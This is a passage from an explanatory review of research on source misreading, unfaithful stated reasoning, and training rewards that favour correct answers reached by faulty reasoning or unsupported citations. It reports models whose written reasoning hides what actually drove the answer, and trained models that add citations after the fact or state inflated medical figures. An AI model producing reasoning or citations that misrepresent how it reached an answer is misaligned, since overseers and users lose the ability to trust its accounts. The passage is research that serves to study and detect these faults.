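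Qi and colleagues used an entailment classifier to compare MIRAGE with models' own citations on long answers, and MIRAGE scored higher for both models. Ding and colleagues did not test that classifier, but their results are a reason to check the comparison against human labels before accepting it.

Even a scorer that agrees perfectly with people measures only whether the cited passage supports the answer. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to answer scientific questions from ten supplied documents. Of the documents the models cited, 90 and 100 per cent respectively were on the organisers' list of relevant ones. But an LLM judge found support in the cited documents for only 42 and 53 per cent of the models' claims. The figure for a simpler system using a smaller model was 74 per cent.

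Michaels and Johnson infer from low support scores that the larger models answered mostly from memory. They also examined some of GPT-5.5's output by hand. But a model that misreads a document also makes claims the document doesn't support, and the judge may have rejected sound syntheses of several passages. The scores cover 47 questions and come from a single judge that the researchers had not calibrated. Rerunning the models without the documents would have tested the inference directly.

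### Whether stated reasoning settles the matter

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked whether 2025 revenue exceeded $40 million, a model might write, "The 2025 column shows 48,200. The amounts are in thousands, so revenue was $48.2 million, which exceeds $40 million." Like a fuller answer, these steps expose more misreadings than a bare "yes", provided that they match the computation that produced the answer.

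Wallat and colleagues compare citations with models' written reasoning, and note research in which models trained to reason often left out information they had evidently used. Researchers can detect such omissions by adding something to the prompt, checking whether it changes the answer, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Van Dort and Heuss cite Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a model's output can appear faithful while its internal computation works differently. Khan and Bhuyan point to VERITAS, a 2025 study of two search agents whose written reasoning did not always match the searches they made, the information they found or the answers they gave.

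*RFEval* (2026) tests the link by inserting a flawed argument into the model's reasoning and examining how the model continues. A model counts as faithful if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer, because its answer agrees with the stated reasoning. It also counts as faithful if it openly corrects the flaw. Unfaithful responses include "silent correction", in which the model departs from the flawed reasoning in its answer without acknowledging the change.

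When a model silently corrects a misreading, its reasoning may name the 2024 column while its answer rests on the 2025 figure. A checker that rejects every answer with a misreading in its reasoning would then reject some answers that the model derived properly. Rejecting them may still be sensible, since a user who reads the explanation would learn the wrong figure. Reasoning that describes the passage correctly makes a misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out. Editing the source can test for one. If the reasoning names the 2025 column, lowering the 2025 figure below the threshold should change the answer.

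### The right passage, still misread

Most of these methods test which source the model depended on, and a model that misreads the right source still depends on it. Suppose a model mistakenly reads the 2024 column and answers "yes, over $40 million". Planted words may not change which passage it cites. Removing the passage changes the answer, and a trace through the model's internals leads back to the correct line.

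Tracing an answer to a more specific place in the passage helps only partly, because a model can attend to the words "in thousands" and still multiply by a million. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) studies the disconnect between where a model attends and whether it answers correctly, in models that read images. It uses datasets that mark the exact region containing the evidence, which lets researchers score attention and correctness separately.

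Editing individual details in a passage is the most direct way to catch such errors, but the tester has to know which details matter and what the answer should be after each edit. A tester who knows this has already read the passage correctly and hardly needs the model's answer. The method therefore works better for testing a model before use, on passages whose correct reading is already known, than for checking each new answer.

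## Correct answers with faulty reasoning, and what training rewards

Developers also train models on questions with known answers, and this training affects how often a model misreads a source. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, code and factual questions, the score often depends only on the final answer.

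A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a group of attempts at the same question. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about revenue over $40 million. In four, it reads the 2025 column and answers "yes". In two, it reads the 2024 column and also answers "yes". In the other two, it makes some other mistake and answers "no". If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each "yes" has an advantage of 0.58 and each "no" an advantage of −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the attempts that used the wrong column exactly as much as those that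 used the right one.

A process check would also examine the steps and could score the two misreadings 0. The four correct readings would then have an advantage of 1, and the other four attempts an advantage of −1. This works only if the checker detects the wrong column and the written steps match the computation behind the answer, which they don't always do.

### Six kinds of fault behind correct answers

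In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied correct answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they had trained on mathematics by rewarding only its final answers. Four annotators helped sort the faults in its solutions into six kinds.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero. The solution is x = 2, so the division is valid. | 34 |
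| Numerical coincidence | The model cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct. | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | The model finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is. This is true, but the model hasn't proved it. | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused working, the model suddenly writes the correct x = 1003. | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral. In this problem it is. | 18 |
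| Irrelevant error | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x. | 15 |

The irrelevant error is the closest to a misread source. Getting the sign of x wrong doesn't change its absolute value, just as reading the wrong column doesn't change the answer to whether revenue exceeded $40 million.

Miracle steps are closer to post-rationalisation, because the model may already have the answer before it writes the working. To test this, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the problem set. In one set the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one 6.4 per cent of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83 per cent of problems with miracle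 steps, compared with 63 per cent of problems with other faults. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers, but accept that they have shown only a correlation.

They also tested larger models on 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had rested on faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These totals apparently include only solutions with a correct answer. Newer models have replaced all four, and the problems were chosen to provoke such faults, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

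### Rewarding the working

Mang and colleagues then replaced the reward for the answer with a reward for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, and a small model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10.

Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer was 57.9 per cent after training on answers and 83.9 per cent after training on rubrics. The difference was larger for the share with at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning, which was 26.7 per cent after training on answers and 62.6 per cent after training on rubrics.

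Rubric training reduced miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps to the answer, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. But irrelevant errors, which most resemble misreadings, rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make a small mistake.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the reasoning was sound, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned to write what Gemini rates highly. A comparison of Gemini's judgements with human labels found no sign of bias towards that model. Of the solutions that received full marks on the rubric, 17.6 per cent still had faulty reasoning.

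### How often verifiers notice

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers detect flawed derivations of correct results. In one example, a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which happens to be the area too. A verifier that compares only final answers will accept the answer.

The benchmark contains about 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. A group of 18 experts labelled the solutions for answer and derivation. The table gives each verifier's accuracy on the whole benchmark, then the share of solutions with correct answers but flawed derivations that it rejected.

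| Verifier | Accuracy on all solutions | Flawed derivations detected |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 70.9% | 8.9% |
| SCI-Verifier | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| xVerify | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% |

The overall scores differ by 11 points, but the best verifier caught ten times as many flawed derivations as the worst. The first four are specialised verifiers, which developers mostly build to compare final answers, so it is unsurprising that they caught few of the flawed derivations. The others are general models that Wang and colleagues prompted to check the derivation separately.

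The way the solutions were selected makes these rates hard to generalise. Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, which partly explains why that model's detection rate is near one half. They also report that 16.98 per cent of responses were "lucky guesses", correct answers with flawed derivations. All the detection rates in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 429, which is 17 per cent of the benchmark, so the 16.98 per cent appears to describe the difficult solutions they kept, not ordinary answers.

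Even a verifier that misses half of the flawed derivations can improve training. Wang and colleagues trained two models with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, first rewarding every correct answer and then only those whose derivation the verifier also accepted. The stricter reward raised average accuracy on seven tests from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for the larger one. The one large exception was SuperGPQA, a test covering many academic subjects, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent.

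### What counts as a faulty argument

Newer models seem to reach correct answers by luck much less often. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each work through 79 hard physics problems in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had a correct answer, and 24 of those contained an error.

In eight of the 24 solutions, the model made the error while exploring an approach or corrected it before answering. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't change the answer. Only two solutions, 1.3 per cent of the correct answers, had no valid argument for their answer.

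Both cases resemble misreadings. One question was whether adding a mute to a violin bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The language model answered "lowers" on the grounds that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency does fall, but for another reason. The other question was how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The language model wrongly treated two of the values as equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still right because both are below 14.

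Much of the difference from Mang and colleagues' results comes from what each study counts. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first false statement and don't treat a missing proof as an error. They would pass the claim that n² + n is always even, because it is true, and probably also the unchecked division by x and the assumption about the triangle. Those three kinds of fault make up 73 of the 131 in Mang and colleagues' table. But Yeadon and colleagues also count false statements that the model later corrects, which adds errors that had no effect on the argument.

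The solutions also came from different sources. Mang and colleagues' table describes a small model trained only on answers, and Wang and colleagues selected solutions that were hard to judge. Yeadon and colleagues used leading models and excluded multiple-choice questions, which are easier to get right by luck. Yeadon and colleagues' count is also uncertain, because human and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79 per cent of the time, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24.

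### When the checker has the answer key

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight models to find the errors, with and without the correct answer. The models flagged a larger share of the solutions with wrong answers when they had the correct one, an increase of 30 percentage points. Having it did not help with the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer but contained an error. On average, the models flagged about 52 per cent of these when they didn't have the answer and 44 per cent when they did, a drop small enough to be due to chance. They also flagged fewer of the sound solutions when they had the answer, about 24 per cent compared with 35 per cent. Having the answer made the models more likely to accept any solution that matched it.

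To test this directly, the researchers gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model had located the error exactly without an answer key, but in 98 of those it passed the solution when told the wrong answer was correct.

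A process check that includes the answer key can therefore behave much like an output check. The key may also be wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. To find out whether a checker can follow an argument, developers should also test it without the key and report its results on correct answers separately.

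### Training on leaky code tests

Training can also reward wrong answers. Developers often score a program by running it on a few test inputs, and a faulty program may give the right output on all of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. One version of a small coding model earned rewards by passing the original tests for 250 programming tasks, about three tests per task. Another had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The experiment used five pairs of training runs, each lasting 400 steps.

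In the runs with the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger set. An audit of all of them confirmed that 1,342, or 47.6 per cent, were wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons unrelated to their correctness, such as a faulty extra test or an invalid input. The 95 per cent interval for the share of wrong programs is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent, because many of the failures came from the same tasks. For two other small models, the shares were 45.4 and 62.8 per cent. Zhang labels this audit exploratory, whereas the main comparison of the two versions was preregistered, with its method and threshold fixed before the results were known.

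In that comparison, the version trained on the larger set of tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the preregistered limit of 1.5.

The model does not seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set made up about the same share of rewarded programs throughout training. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, among programs that passed only the weaker tests, untrained models already produced the same wrong output at least as often as trained models did. Zhang concludes that the reward selected errors the model was already making. This fits how GRPO works, since a wrong program that passes gets no more reward than a correct one. The study covers only short training runs on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results could differ for larger models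 or longer training.

### Better answers with worse citations

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found a clearer drawback. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, list its evidence with citations, and then answer. The table compares three versions. A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if the cited source doesn't support it.

| Training | Correct answers | Unsupported claims |
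|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Examples, then rewards that also depend on evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but nearly doubled the rate of unsupported claims. In the researchers' example, a model correctly recommends a heart drug but claims it cuts events by 38 per cent, when the trial found 14 per cent. A doctor who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments.

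Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. The rates are consistent with this, but misread sources could also explain them.

In the third version, an entailment classifier checked every claim against its citation. If any claim failed, the model got no credit for a correct answer and received a penalty. This version also rewarded the model for relevant searches and for making fewer searches overall, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the evidence check. A claim can pass that check even if the model didn't use the cited source.

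In both training studies, training on answers improved answers to new questions. The medical model's explanations got worse, but Zhang did not measure the quality of explanations, so the two studies don't conflict.

### Lucky guesses and evidence

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies answers by whether they are correct and whether the evidence supports the model's reasoning. An entailment classifier compares the reasoning with each part of the evidence. The score is the probability that the evidence supports the reasoning minus the probability that the evidence contradicts it. Reasoning that scores above 0.5 counts as grounded, and reasoning that scores below −0.5 counts as contradicted. When the reasoning is contradicted, a correct answer is called a "lucky guess" and an incorrect answer is called a "hallucination".

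By this definition, a model that answers "yes, over $40 million" because "2025 revenue was $44.6 million" has made a lucky guess. If the model instead leaves out the words "from continuing operations", its answer should count as weakly supported. If it writes only "yes", there is no reasoning to check.

When eight models were tested on heart diagnoses without document retrieval, lucky guesses made up between 6.2 and 26.0 per cent of each model's predictions. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, slightly above its 24.9 per cent rate of correct diagnoses with grounded reasoning. Some of these lucky guesses may be false alarms, because the method uses whichever part of the patient's record gives the strongest score in either direction, so one apparent contradiction can outweigh several weaker signs of support.

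Tamo and colleagues then trained models with a reward of up to 1 point for format, 1 for correctness and 2 for grounding. A wrong answer with fully grounded reasoning therefore earns 3 points, while a correct answer with fully contradicted reasoning earns 2. This did not harm accuracy in their tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the diagnosis score rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose from 31.8 to 61.6 per cent. Part of the second gain may come from the model learning to score well on the classifier, since they used the same kind of score in both the reward and the evaluation.

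Developers can also give a model the correct answer, ask it to explain why the answer is right, and train on the explanation. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* reports that such explanations often don't match the reference reasoning, even for questions the model can answer by itself. Giving the model the evidence helped substantially on one set of questions but less consistently on another.

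### Whether answer rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewards for correct answers already improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With many attempts per question, the average advantages under GRPO are:

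sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If α is greater than β and the scores vary, the average advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for faulty reasoning, so training should make sound reasoning more common. For misreadings, β is the *s* of the earlier calculations, the chance that a misread answer is correct anyway. For a yes/no question with *p* = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the average advantage is 0.23 for sound reasoning and −2.06 for faulty reasoning.

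However, the theorem concerns the average faulty attempt, and training can still reward a particular fault. In the example with eight attempts, the four faulty ones have an average advantage of −0.58, as the theorem predicts, but the two that read the 2024 column have an advantage of 0.58. If training eliminates the "no" answers and leaves two correct readings for every column misreading, faulty attempts fall from a half to a third of the total, while column misreadings rise from a quarter to a third. Every answer is then correct, so the scores no longer vary and this question provides no further training signal.

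Wen and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a model with 32 billion parameters and had another model judge its reasoning. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first training steps, and the gains carried over to new competition problems. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of those solutions still had faulty reasoning. They also accept that sound reasoning may not always be more likely than faulty reasoning to produce a correct answer, in which case training could reinforce the faulty reasoning.

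Their argument is strongest when the training questions are varied enough that a faulty method will fail on some of them. Threshold questions alone may not be varied enough, but a mix of threshold and exact-figure questions usually would be. The case for checking the process is strongest when the same shortcut works throughout training. For example, a model trained only on full-year accounts could always use the start-of-year balance in place of the year-earlier balance and never lose a reward. Adding quarterly accounts would expose that shortcut without a process check. But harder questions don't prevent errors in anything the reward doesn't measure, so a developer who wants accurate citations has to score the citations too.
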